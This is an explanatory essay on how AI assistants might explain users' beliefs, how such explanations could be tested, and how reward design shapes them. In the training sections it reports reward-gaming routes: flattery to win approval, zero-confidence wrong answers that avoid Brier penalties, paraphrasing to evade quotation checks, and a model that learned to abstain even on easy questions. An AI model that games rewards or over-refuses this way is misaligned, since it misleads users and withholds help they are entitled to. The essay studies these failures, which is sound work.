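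An account of a user's opinions has to improve on predictions made without it. Readers might predict Karin's answers fairly well just from knowing her age and that she opposes nuclear power. In one comparison in *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs*, a model's score on political questions rose from 51.3 with no information about a person to 58.8 when the model was given their demographic details and some of their other opinions. An account would have to raise the score above 58.8 to add anything to those predictions.

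The choice of questions also matters. If researchers ask Karin whether she would support nuclear power once engineers had solved the waste problem, she will probably say yes, because she believes waste is her reason for opposing it. The assistant would then score well for repeating her theory. Researchers would do better to ask for opinions she already holds on other subjects, or to show some participants good evidence that a waste store is safe and see whether their opposition drops.

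Even then, as with Karin's distrust of large companies, a description can predict opinions without explaining them.

### Comparing an account with a stranger's

People's ratings can't replace these tests. Chen and colleagues asked people how plausible each explanation was and found almost no correlation (about 0.01) between an explanation's rating and its precision. Ratings are more useful when people also rate an account written for somebody else.

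Each participant would read several accounts without knowing which one was about them, and rate each out of 7. If people gave their own account an average of 5.8 and a stranger's 5.5, most of the 5.8 would reflect things that fit both people, as in Forer's class, where everyone got the same description. A difference of 2 points would show that the accounts contained something specific to each person.

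The stranger has to hold the same opinion, or people could recognize their own account from the first sentence. The researchers would also have to remove quotations and details, such as the brother's essay, that would reveal whose account it is. The accounts should be about equally flattering, since people might otherwise choose the one they most want to be true.

This test measures whether people recognise themselves in an account. Karin would probably prefer her own account to a stranger's because it contains her argument about waste, whether or not waste is why she holds her view.

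### Identifying a person and explaining her

An account can be specific to Karin, help others predict her opinions, and still be wrong about why she holds them. Šekrst and Geld describe the same problem in the natural language autoencoder, a tool for reading what happens inside language models. One part of the tool turns a snapshot of a model's internal activity into a short English description, and a second part rebuilds the snapshot from that description. The tool counts as successful if the rebuilt snapshot is close to the original.

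They give the example of a two-part description. One part links the activity to apologetic words such as "unfortunately", and the other interprets it as the model deciding to break bad news gently. The link to apologetic words identifies the activity and may be all the tool needs to rebuild the snapshot, so the tool might do this just as well if the interpretation of what the activity does were false.

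To check the explanation, researchers have to change the model's internal activity. In one experiment, researchers asked a model for the capital of the state that contains Dallas and found activity that seemed to represent Texas. When they replaced it with the activity for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". If the Texas activity had played no part in producing the answer, replacing it should have made no difference.

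Šekrst and Geld connect this with a distinction drawn by the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon between reporting what was on one's mind during a task and explaining why one did something. Someone can usually be trusted to say that coriander tastes of soap to them. If they add that this is why they left the restaurant early, they are making a causal claim and could be wrong while sounding just as sure. The same distinction applies to "Waste was on your mind when you wrote in March" and "waste is why you are against nuclear power". Karin's March message is good evidence for the first claim, but only changing the waste problem, or what she believes about it, could properly test the second.

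The criticism is a little harsh on the tool's developers, who already advise users to treat its descriptions as hypotheses and checked their own main findings by other means. Descriptions that only identify something can also be useful as hypotheses. If an account picks out what Karin keeps returning to, a researcher could use it to decide what to vary first.

### Reversing the opinion

An assistant might explain opinions it agrees with by giving reasons, and attribute the others to upbringing or fear. Researchers could test this with pairs of invented users who have the same history but opposite opinions. For example, both users grew up near a power station, have read about waste and carbon emissions, and distrust large companies, but one supports a new reactor and the other opposes it. The assistant explains each opinion in a separate conversation. People who don't know the study's purpose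 then use the rewording test from Malle's coding scheme to sort the assistant's claims into reasons and causal history.

Suppose 80 per cent of the claims about supporters give reasons, but only 50 per cent of those about opponents do. Since the histories are identical, the opinion must have produced the difference. However, the histories must contain material that suits both sides, or the assistant may have found fewer reasons to quote for one of them. Running the test on many topics would show whether the assistant favours one political side or treats any unusual opinion as needing a cause.

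Explaining the two people's views differently isn't always a mistake. If opponents of nuclear power got their view from their parents more often than supporters did, an assistant could justifiably say so about people in general. But it couldn't state as fact that this opponent did, because the opponent's history contains no more evidence of parental influence than the supporter's.

Equal treatment wouldn't show that the accounts were accurate, either. An assistant that flatters everybody would give both users excellent reasons.

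### The smallest set that gives an error rate

Two of these tests, checking quotations against the transcript and randomising an influence, are enough for a usable error rate. Researchers could run both on the same people. Participants would talk to an assistant for a few weeks. The researchers would keep every message, then randomly decide who reads which of several articles, at least one of which has no effect. The assistant would give its probabilities for each article before explaining participants' opinions as it ordinarily would.

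The transcript check gives the share of "you said" claims that are wrong, and the experiment can give a similar figure for claims about causes. Suppose the assistant tells 200 supporters, without hedging, that an article convinced them. Before the experiment, it had placed all of them in a group where support turned out to be 60 per cent with the article and 30 per cent without it. If the article put nobody off, about half of the 200 would have been supporters anyway, so about 100 of the statements are wrong. The researchers should report this figure separately from the one for quotations, because a combined figure could hide a high error rate on causes if the assistant quotes people perfectly. They should also report how often the assistant named no cause, since an assistant that never names one makes no such errors.

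Neither test measures the accuracy of claims about people's reasons. To check these, researchers could ask participants to write down their reasons before seeing the assistant's account. Their answers would be good evidence of what they think supports their view, but not of why they continue to hold it.

The experiment still couldn't test the claim about Karin's film. Šekrst and Geld suggest that when some of a tool's claims can't be checked, its error rate on the checkable ones should serve as a minimum for the rest. That is a sensible starting point in Karin's case, because the assistant has far less evidence about her adolescence than about an article someone read an hour ago, though uncheckable claims aren't guaranteed to be worse. If the assistant is wrong about half of the causes it names in the experiment, she should expect it to be wrong at least that often about the last thirty years.

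## How models could be trained to give accurate accounts

Researchers who can score an account can also use the score to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to the same question, a program scores them, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. If the score rewards something other than the truth, training will move the model's accounts towards that instead.

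| What earns the reward | What the model learns to write | How a false account can score well |
|---|---|---|
| The user's approval | Accounts that feel right | It flatters the user or would fit almost anyone |
| A match with the reasons the user gives | The user's own theory | The user is wrong in the same way |
| Correct predictions of what people do | Accounts that help to predict behaviour | A wrong story can still imply the right behaviour |
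| A match with a cause that researchers set or measured | Accounts that name the true cause | The cause happens to be the one the model always names |

Known causes are the only one of these training signals that directly rewards a model for identifying the true causes of a belief, but they are available only where someone has run an experiment. People's approval of an explanation is the easiest signal to collect but the worst for training accurate explanations, because people readily accept false accounts of their own views.

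### Learning from people's stated reasons

The private notes that Jin and colleagues collected from chatbot users are an obvious source of training data, and the researchers have already used some of them. They took answers that users had privately disliked, had a model rewrite them to address the complaints, and trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, to prefer the new versions. Its score on Arena-Hard, a test of following instructions, rose from 22.5 to 48.1. When the rewrites relied only on users' next messages, the score reached 43.6. The notes revealed 1,000 cases of dissatisfaction, compared with 450 in the messages.

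This worked because people know what they dislike about an answer they have just read. Jin and colleagues trained only on these reactions and left people's reasons to later research. Training on reasons would probably help a model understand why someone sent a message, since people can usually say why they sent it. But training on Karin's explanation of why she opposes nuclear power would only make a model better at reproducing her mistake.

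### Learning to predict choices

Rewarding predictions avoids relying on what people say about themselves. Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, tried this with gambles. One problem offered $27 for certain, or a 90 per cent chance of $25 and a 10 per cent chance of $92. The researchers gave 13,102 such problems to Qwen-2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). It had to reason step by step and then predict what share of people would choose each option. It wrote 12 answers per problem, and each earned

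reward = 1 − |predicted share − actual share|

If 71 per cent of people took a gamble and the model predicted 60 per cent, its reward was 0.89. It could receive up to 0.5 more for formatting its answer correctly, with the prediction after the reasoning. Training then favoured answers that scored above the average of the 12. The reward did not depend on the content of the reasoning, so training could improve the reasoning only insofar as that led to better predictions.

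On 1,462 new problems, training reduced the model's mean squared error from 0.0694 to 0.0148, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 12 percentage points. The researchers also fine-tuned a copy of the model on the correct percentages with no reasoning. Its error was 0.0144, which is not significantly different from that of the model trained to explain the choices (p = 0.56).

The reasoning affected the model's predictions. When the researchers gave the trained model's reasoning to the untrained model, the untrained model's error fell to 0.0212. When they gave the untrained model's reasoning to the trained model, the trained model's error rose to 0.0695. This is good evidence that the model used its reasoning, but not that people reasoned the same way.

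For a better check on the explanations, the researchers replaced the human choices with choices from rules they had written themselves.

| Source of the choices | What happened to the explanations |
|---|---|
| Real people | They mostly cited expected value (the average payoff) and dislike of risk |
| A rule that always picks the higher expected value | They turned to calculating and comparing expected values, but still sometimes cited dislike of risk |
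| A rule that favours the option with fewer possible outcomes | Complexity rose from about the 16th to about the 6th most common theme |
| Random numbers | They often turned into gibberish, and the model always predicted 50 per cent |

Zhu, Xie and colleagues take this as evidence that the explanations adapt to the data, and the explanations clearly do. But in the experiment on complexity, they matched the data only loosely. Only the number of outcomes determined the choices, and the model learned to predict those choices almost perfectly, with a reward close to 0.97 out of 1. Yet five other themes were still more common in its explanations. This may be partly because the model's instructions still asked about human behaviour. GPT-4.1, which sorted the themes, may also have classed some remarks about complexity under other themes. Still, rewarding a model for its predictions does little to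 discourage a false explanation that doesn't make the predictions worse.

The method also explains the choices of groups, not individuals. If 71 per cent of people take a gamble, perhaps 71 in 100 would always take it, or perhaps everyone would take it about seven times in ten. The reward is the same in both cases, and an account of the 71 per cent can't explain why any one person took the gamble.

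Twenty volunteers, mostly researchers and graduate students, found the trained model's reasoning more reasonable than the untrained model's in 61.5 per cent of comparisons, but this again measures whether people approve of the reasoning. The method depends on a capable model. With the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the error was 0.0526 after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.0162 after ordinary fine-tuning. Zhu, Xie and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning only brings out theories the model has already absorbed, so it would be unlikely to find a cause that nobody has described.

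### Predicting one person

*Recon* (Zhu, Miroyan et al., 2026) applied a similar idea to eight individuals, including two Supreme Court justices and two British prime ministers. A model saw what a person had said in a conversation and wrote four possible explanations for it. The model then tried to reconstruct the person's words from the rest of the conversation and one explanation at a time. The researchers kept the explanation that gave the closest reconstruction.

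The researchers illustrate the idea with someone who orders orange juice in a café. "I was feeling thirsty" fits the order but would lead most people to expect water. "I like orange juice" makes the order predictable, so it scores higher.

The researchers tested whether the selected explanations were useful by having a model use them to predict what the same person would say in other conversations. Excluding ties, an AI judge preferred these predictions to ones based on unselected explanations 54.7 per cent of the time. When the researchers used the reconstruction score as a training reward, the figure was 70.0 per cent for one small model but 50.0 per cent, or no gain, for a larger one. When they rewarded a model only for predicting the remark, the figure was 38.4 per cent, meaning its explanations were worse than unselected ones. Rewarding predictions alone did produce helpful reasoning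 about the gambles, perhaps because a gamble has only two options while a remark could be almost anything.

Zhu, Miroyan and colleagues say that a good reconstruction doesn't establish someone's true reasoning. If the customer ordered orange juice because the waiter suggested it, "I like orange juice" would still score well. For a belief like Karin's, this kind of reward could even favor a wrong explanation over the true one. Plenty of people must have seen a frightening film about a reactor at fifteen without turning against nuclear power, so the film is a poor basis for predicting her opinion. "She worries about waste and distrusts large companies" predicts it much better, so it would score higher.

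### Learning from known causes

Plunkett and colleagues had set the weights behind each character's preferences at random, so they knew, for example, how much ceiling height mattered in Macbeth's choice of flat. In a second round of training, they showed the models correct reports of these weights for half of the 100 characters, then tested them on the other half. The correlation between the weights the models reported and the weights they used rose from 0.54 to 0.74 for GPT-4o, and from 0.50 to 0.75 for GPT-4o mini.

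The researchers then tested the models on 100 new characters who had not appeared in any training example, so the models had to rely on their own assumptions, such as which breakfast cereal Jean Valjean would prefer. The correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for the smaller model. For comparison, people choosing between homes averaged 0.80 or higher.

The new characters are a weaker test than the old ones, because a model can use common sense both to choose a cereal and to report what mattered, without any access to how it chose. But common sense alone doesn't explain why training on random weights helped. Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspect.

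Atkinson and colleagues took up that question in October 2026. They distinguish a faithful report, which is accurate, from a grounded one, which is produced by the process it describes. A model might choose flats using one mechanism and describe its choices using another whose descriptions happen to be accurate. They call such a model a "correct confabulator", and its report, though true, would be a confabulation under the definition used here.

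To look for grounding, the researchers built 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair made nearly the same choices, but only one reported its weights accurately. The researchers estimated how much each newly trained part contributed to choosing and to reporting, then compared the two patterns. A similarity of 1 would mean the same parts mattered in the same proportions. The average was 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others. They also switched on only the parts that mattered most for one task and measured how much of the other task's behaviour returned. The accurate models needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts to recover the same amount.

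This is decent evidence that accurate reports drew partly on the mechanisms that made the choices. But the two groups' scores overlapped, so the measure can't show whether any one model's report did. The result also doesn't settle how Plunkett and colleagues' training works, because Atkinson and colleagues never trained their models on reports, and accurate reporting emerged as the models were trained to choose. Training on correct reports might strengthen the connection between a model's reports and the mechanisms behind its choices, or it might teach the model to give correct answers in some other way.

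### From explaining itself to explaining a user

In these experiments, models had to describe their own processes, which seems to be an advantage. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained models to describe causes that the researchers had established by intervening, for example by deleting a hint from a question to see whether the answer changed. Models generally explained themselves better than other models explained them. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76 out of 100 at describing what certain features inside it respond to, compared with 70 for Qwen3-8B and 74 for the much larger Llama-3.1-70B. Two close relatives of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77, so being similar to the model being explained may matter as much as being that model.

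An assistant has neither advantage with Karin, since it has no access to her mind and isn't a near-copy of her. Training could carry over to users only if what they write contains traces of what influenced them, and no training will help a model find a film that left no trace in a year of messages. The traces would also have to mean much the same in new users as in the experiments' participants, and what a model learns about influences from the same afternoon would have to apply to influences from decades ago. Plunkett and colleagues' training carried over to new characters, but only on the same task of reporting weights.

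Researchers could test whether a model uses a participant's messages by replacing them with another participant's. If its accounts of the first participant's beliefs remain just as accurate, the model has learned what influences people in general rather than what influenced that participant.

### A proposed recipe

The training method proposed below combines data from known-cause tests, a proper scoring rule, credit for abstaining, and a penalty for invented quotations. A model could game every part of it.

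To collect training data in which the causes are known, researchers would repeat the randomised experiment with the reactor article on many topics. Before anyone read an article, the model would see a participant's messages and state a probability q. In the reactor experiment, q is the probability that a participant who reads the article and ends up supporting the reactor would not have supported it without the article.

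Training needs a reward for each participant, even though nobody can tell whom the article won over. If the article puts nobody off, these rewards give the same ranking on average as the Brier score:

| Participant | Reward |
|---|---|
| Supports the reactor and read the article | 2q − q² |
| Supports the reactor without having read it | −2q |
| Opposes the reactor | 0 |

Supporters who never read the article cost the model points, so it can't profit by crediting the article with people who would have supported the reactor anyway. With support at 60 per cent among readers and 45 per cent among the others, a model that gives everyone the same q earns, adding the averages for the two groups,

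0.60 × (2q − q²) − 0.45 × 2q = 0.30q − 0.60q²

This is highest at q = 0.25, which is the correct share.

A model could earn much of this reward by learning how persuasive each article is and ignoring the participant. To prevent that, researchers could reward the model only for improving on the average answer for each article. The model could also learn to name whatever a person has just read as the reason for their belief, and then do the same with real users. This is another reason to include articles that have no effect.

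A scoring rule is proper if a model gets its best expected score by stating the probability it has grounds for. The Brier score is proper, but using it as the only reward can lead to wrong answers when the model also chooses what to say. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions and state its confidence. On easy mathematics problems, its accuracy was 95.4 per cent with a reward for correct answers and 0.03 per cent with a reward based only on the Brier score.

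Under the Brier score alone, a model with a 70 per cent chance of being right that honestly says so can expect a penalty of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, while a model that gives a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets no penalty. Adding 1 point for a correct answer raises the honest model's expected reward to 0.7 − 0.21 = 0.49, which is more than the zero it would get by giving up. But when Tan and colleagues doubled the weight of the Brier score, a model with less than an even chance of being right could expect a higher reward by giving up. On the hardest questions in one reading test, accuracy was 9.6 per cent with the doubled weight, compared with 21.0 per cent when the reward was for correctness alone.

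An assistant could cheat in the same way by naming absurd causes for Karin's view and giving each a probability of zero. Fixing the list of possible causes in advance would prevent this during the experiments, and rewarding the assistant for identifying the right cause would discourage it elsewhere. The assistant could also state careful probabilities and then write a confident account that ignores them, so the researchers would have to score the account's wording too.

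**Credit for abstaining.** *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes the usual scheme as giving a positive reward for a correct answer, nothing for abstaining and a fixed penalty for a wrong answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses λ points, answering has a higher expected score than abstaining when the chance of being right is above λ / (1 + λ), which is 75 per cent for a penalty of 3. Because the penalty is set during training, a company that later wanted a more cautious assistant would generally have to retrain it.

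A model can game this most easily by never answering. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a small model that stopped answering while training on a mixture of easy and hard questions. Within ten training steps, its typical probability of answering an easy question fell from nearly 1 to below 0.01. When the researchers forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94 per cent of the time. The hard questions had taught it to abstain in general, and once it stopped answering, it no longer received the rewards that would have taught it to start again.

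The researchers chose the mixture so that answering everything would lose points, and they note that other projects have used similar rewards without this happening. But answering everything would probably lose points with explanations of long-held beliefs too, because there is usually little evidence for a cause. An assistant might then refuse to explain a user's choice even when it was made that morning and the reasons were obvious.

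Stating the penalty in the instructions may not help much, since *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reports that trained models hardly responded to it in experiments. Che and colleagues recommend training the model to always answer and state its confidence, and setting the confidence threshold for abstaining only when people use the model. In their experiments, this raised both accuracy and the share of questions answered. When explaining why a user believes something, the model would always give its probabilities, and the software would replace the low ones with an admission that it can't tell. Researchers would then give credit for abstaining when they evaluate the finished assistant.

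To penalize invented quotations during training, a program can compare every quotation with the transcript and deduct points for words the user never wrote. A model could avoid the penalty by replacing quotations with phrases such as "you've often suggested", or by cutting a genuine quotation short. If Karin had written "I used to think nobody knows where to put the waste", quoting only the last seven words would pass the check but misrepresent her. The checker would therefore have to require a source for every claim about what the user said, and read the whole message the source comes from.

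Genuine quotations shouldn't earn points of their own either, or the model would learn to decorate its guesses with them.

To find out whether the full training method had taught the model anything general, researchers would have to test it on a kind of influence absent from its training. For example, they could train it on the influence of articles, then test it on the influence of conversations with friends from several months earlier.

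## What an assistant should say when it cannot know the cause

Even a well-trained model will often have too little evidence to say what caused a belief, and it still has to reply. Suppose a user named Marcus asks, "Why do I distrust vaccines?" His assistant has two relevant messages from him. In June he wrote that drug companies hide bad trial results, and in September he asked whether it is dangerous to faint after an injection. The assistant could reply in any of these ways.

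| Kind of reply | What the assistant writes |
|---|---|
| Confident account | "You distrust vaccines because drug companies hide bad results. You look past the official story and think for yourself." |
| Labelled hypotheses | "I can't tell what made you distrust them. In June you wrote that drug companies hide bad trial results, so that may be part of it. In September you asked about fainting after an injection, so needles may bother you, unless you were asking for someone else. Family often matters too, but I know nothing about yours." |
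| Questions | "Can you remember a time when you didn't distrust them? If so, what was going on when that changed? And would you feel the same about a vaccine that came as a nasal spray?" |
| Refusal | "I don't know, and anything I said would be a guess. If you're deciding about a particular vaccine, I can go through the evidence with you." |

The confident account is quick to read and gives Marcus a definite claim he can reject. If he had made a choice that morning and explained it at length, it would be right to state the reason plainly instead of listing hypotheses. But here the first sentence turns a single remark from June into the cause of his distrust, and the second is flattery that would fit almost anyone. The reply also states as fact that drug companies hide results. This gives Marcus an argument against vaccines and may make him more distrustful, which matters if he has to decide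 about an injection next week.

The hypotheses are more accurate because each one comes with its evidence. If Marcus asked about fainting on his daughter's behalf, he can say so. The reply is also less likely to push him in one direction, since it mentions a reason that makes his distrust look well founded and a fear that doesn't. But he may assume the list includes the true cause, even though the assistant had only two messages to draw on. The labels could also be clearer, because his June message is strong evidence that he finds the argument about drug companies convincing but weak evidence that his distrust began with it.

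Questions can bring up things that the assistant has no record of. Marcus might remember that he never minded vaccinations until he fainted at school. The question about the nasal spray helps separate the two hypotheses, because someone afraid of needles should mind a spray less, while someone who distrusts the manufacturers should mind it just as much. But his answer would only be a prediction about himself. The wording also needs care, because "What did your parents tell you about vaccines?" suggests that they told him something, and misleading questions from a chatbot gave people false memories of a crime they had watched on video. Thinking about his distrust could also weaken it, as seems to have happened to people who talked to the "street epistemologist" chatbot or simply reflected on their beliefs. This kind of reply respects Marcus's ability to work things out, but it doesn't give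 him a quick answer if he wanted one.

Refusing avoids any false claim about Marcus and does the least to change his mind. The offer to go through the evidence is also useful, because a vaccine's safety doesn't depend on why he doubts it. If the assistant had no relevant messages and could only rely on a stereotype, this would be the best of the four replies. But the assistant has two relevant messages, so refusing withholds something he could use. An assistant that has learned to abstain too readily would give this reply to everyone.

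No study appears to have compared these four replies. For Marcus, the most sensible reply is probably a short mixture of an admission that the assistant can't tell, the two hypotheses with their evidence, and the question about the nasal spray.

### Whether hedging and sources help

Careful wording helps only if it affects how people use the answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, had 308 people answer difficult factual questions with help from a fictional language model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it included links to sources.

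Explanations made people rely more on Theta's answers, right or wrong. Sources made people rely less on wrong answers and more on right ones, though the increase was smaller than with explanations. People also relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, but only three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so, which is very little evidence. When people saw an explanation, sources or both, they were more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. That would be a drawback for Marcus, who needs to question the assistant's guesses.

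The evidence on hedging is mixed. Kim and colleagues report that in earlier studies, some ways of expressing uncertainty helped people rely on a language model appropriately, and others didn't. They also mention a study of AI search in which people rarely clicked on the links.

Sources may work less well for claims about a user's mind. One factual question in the researchers' preliminary study was whether Paris had hosted the Summer Olympics more times than Tokyo, which a good source can settle. Marcus's June message can only confirm that he wrote it. Quoting it after "because" could even make a wrong explanation look proven, so the assistant should use the quotation to support what Marcus said and state the claim about the cause separately.

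### Which inferences people accept

In a May 2026 study, Monteiro and colleagues asked 18 regular ChatGPT users how they felt about a system drawing conclusions about them. The researchers' tool drew inferences from each person's ChatGPT history and showed which messages each inference was based on. In sessions of about 90 minutes, participants rated 12 inferences each, except for one person who rated 11. Participants picked half of the inferences, and the tool picked the other half because it had classified them as sensitive.

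Average comfort was 4.0 on a five-point scale, and people mostly reported feeling interested, not upset. One person compared the tool to a journal. But 14 of the 18 people were uncomfortable with at least one inference, and they were least comfortable with inferences that were both intrusive and surprising.

| How people rated the inference | Number of inferences | Average comfort (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|
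| Lowest on both intrusiveness and surprise | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

One woman read that she might be socially isolated and said, "Oh, my God, it knows." She didn't dispute the inference, but she hadn't expected that the system could draw it from her conversations. Marcus might react the same way to a remark about needles if he had forgotten the question he asked in September. Quoting the question would at least show him where the idea came from.

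People did not always welcome accurate inferences. For 23 of the inferences they rated as accurate, they saw little use in the system having that information. They were uncomfortable with 15 accurate inferences and 22 inaccurate ones. Some mistakes arose because the tool treated a task as a description of the person. For example, it inferred that one participant was interested in acting when they had only been brainstorming for a course.

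Participants wanted to see the evidence for an inference, correct it if it was wrong, limit who could use it, and have it expire if it was relevant to only one task. They were fairly comfortable with the AI company using inferences to improve their conversations (3.75 out of 5), but much less comfortable with advertisers using them (2.58) or other companies' tools acting on them (2.34).

The sample was small, and most participants were young and knew AI well. The inferences also came from the researchers' tool, so ChatGPT itself might have drawn different ones.

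Letting users correct inferences makes sense for claims about what they said or think, but it is riskier for claims about causes. If the assistant saved both of its guesses and let Marcus delete the wrong one, he might keep the one about drug companies because it is more flattering. The assistant should then record that Marcus agreed with this explanation, without treating it as established.

### What developers ask of their models

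OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the October 2026 version groups the guidance around five values, two of which bear directly on Marcus's question. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the value of honesty and transparency requires a model to tell the truth about its knowledge, actions and doubts. The value of human agency requires it to help people understand things better and make their own decisions. The confident account doesn't meet the standard of honesty, while the refusal is honest but does little to help Marcus understand himself.

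The new Spec also has a section on using past conversations and stored memories. Cornelißen (2026) reports in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* that the model should distinguish what the user said from what it has inferred, and shouldn't treat a one-off request as a lasting preference. When something is unclear or sensitive, the model should state its assumption or ask. These rules favour labelling hypotheses as hypotheses and asking questions.

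Another rule in that section requires the model to give full and correct answers about how it used context. This is hard to follow because a model has no record of which message led to which sentence. It could truthfully tell Marcus which of his messages were in its context, but not which ones shaped its explanation.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a model that "privately decides" what a person really wants, which OpenAI regards as undermining the person's agency. Its example is an angry email that the user might later regret sending. The model may point this out and help the user reflect, but it shouldn't act as if the user had already made the decision it predicts. The passage is about wishes and decisions, but the same reasoning applies to beliefs. The assistant could suggest that needles might bother Marcus, but it shouldn't announce that they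 are the real reason for his distrust.

None of the rules that Cornelißen and Mowshowitz describe deals specifically with explaining a user's own beliefs, but more general guidance also applies. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list an August update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits". Marcus's question rests on an unsupported premise if he assumes the assistant can find the cause.

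Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that the Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and that the company admits its models don't yet fully follow it.

Anthropic calls its equivalent for its Claude models a constitution. Mowshowitz contrasts the constitution's emphasis on character and virtue with the Spec's principles and rules of action. A rule about separating what users said from what the model concluded is fairly easy to check against a transcript. A trait such as honesty is harder to judge from a single answer, but it could guide a model in cases that no rule covers, and explaining people's beliefs to them may well be one.

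### When nobody asked

Suppose Marcus asks only about the side effects of the flu vaccine, and the assistant adds that he is probably asking because he is afraid of needles. Even if this is true, the remark implies that his question is a symptom of fear and not worth taking seriously. It would also be intrusive and surprising, the combination that participants in Monteiro and colleagues' study liked least. And it would break a rule in the Spec, quoted by Cornelißen, that a model shouldn't "use or mention context merely because it is available".

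If Marcus has asked about the same side effect nine times in one night, though, an assistant could mention it, as a considerate friend probably would. It should describe only what he did, as in "you've asked about this nine times tonight," which he can check by scrolling up. "You need to feel in control" would be another guess about his motives.

### When the user is in distress

In an earlier version of the Spec, OpenAI (2025) told the model that in conversations about mental health it should help users feel heard and explore what they were experiencing, and should avoid giving diagnoses or "pretending to know what the user is going through".

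In one of OpenAI's examples, a user believes that television newscasters can read their thoughts. If the user seems calm, a good reply gently asks whether the newscasters have ever failed to mention what the user was thinking. In a second version, the user says that this is becoming stressful and asks why the newscasters might be targeting them. OpenAI marks the same question down in that case because it ignores the distress. The better reply admits that the model can't say why newscasters would single the user out. It raises stress as a possible cause, but only by saying that some people have such experiences under stress, and it suggests talking to a clinician or someone the user trusts.

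Marcus has no delusions, but he might write at three in the morning that his baby's first vaccination is tomorrow and he can't stop shaking. The assistant should first address his fear and any practical questions about the appointment. They can discuss where his distrust came from once he is calmer, if he still wants to know. Tracing his fear to fainting at school might comfort or humiliate him, and the assistant has no good way to tell which.

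### When the user wants a definite answer

Marcus might also read the list of hypotheses and write, "Stop hedging and just tell me." This is a fair complaint, because an assistant that hedges everything never commits to an answer that could be wrong. The assistant could answer, "If I had to pick one, I'd say the drug companies, because that's the only reason you've given me. I could easily be wrong." This gives Marcus a definite answer and lets him see how little evidence supports it.

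A percentage means little, however precise it sounds, unless tests on cases with known causes have shown that the assistant's percentages are well calibrated. In Lee's study, most models' percentages weren't well calibrated.

If Marcus then asks, "It's the needles, isn't it?", the assistant has learned what he suspects but has no new evidence about the cause. It should say that the needles could be the cause, without becoming more certain because he suggested them.

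In the 2025 Spec's medical example of the same problem, a user who gets dizzy on standing up asks what is wrong. OpenAI rejects the reply "You have orthostatic hypotension", the name for a sudden drop in blood pressure on standing. It prefers a reply that gives this as the typical explanation, along with a note that there are many possible causes and advice on when to see a doctor. The doctor can measure the user's blood pressure. Marcus has no equivalent test, but he could ask his sister whether he minded vaccinations as a boy.
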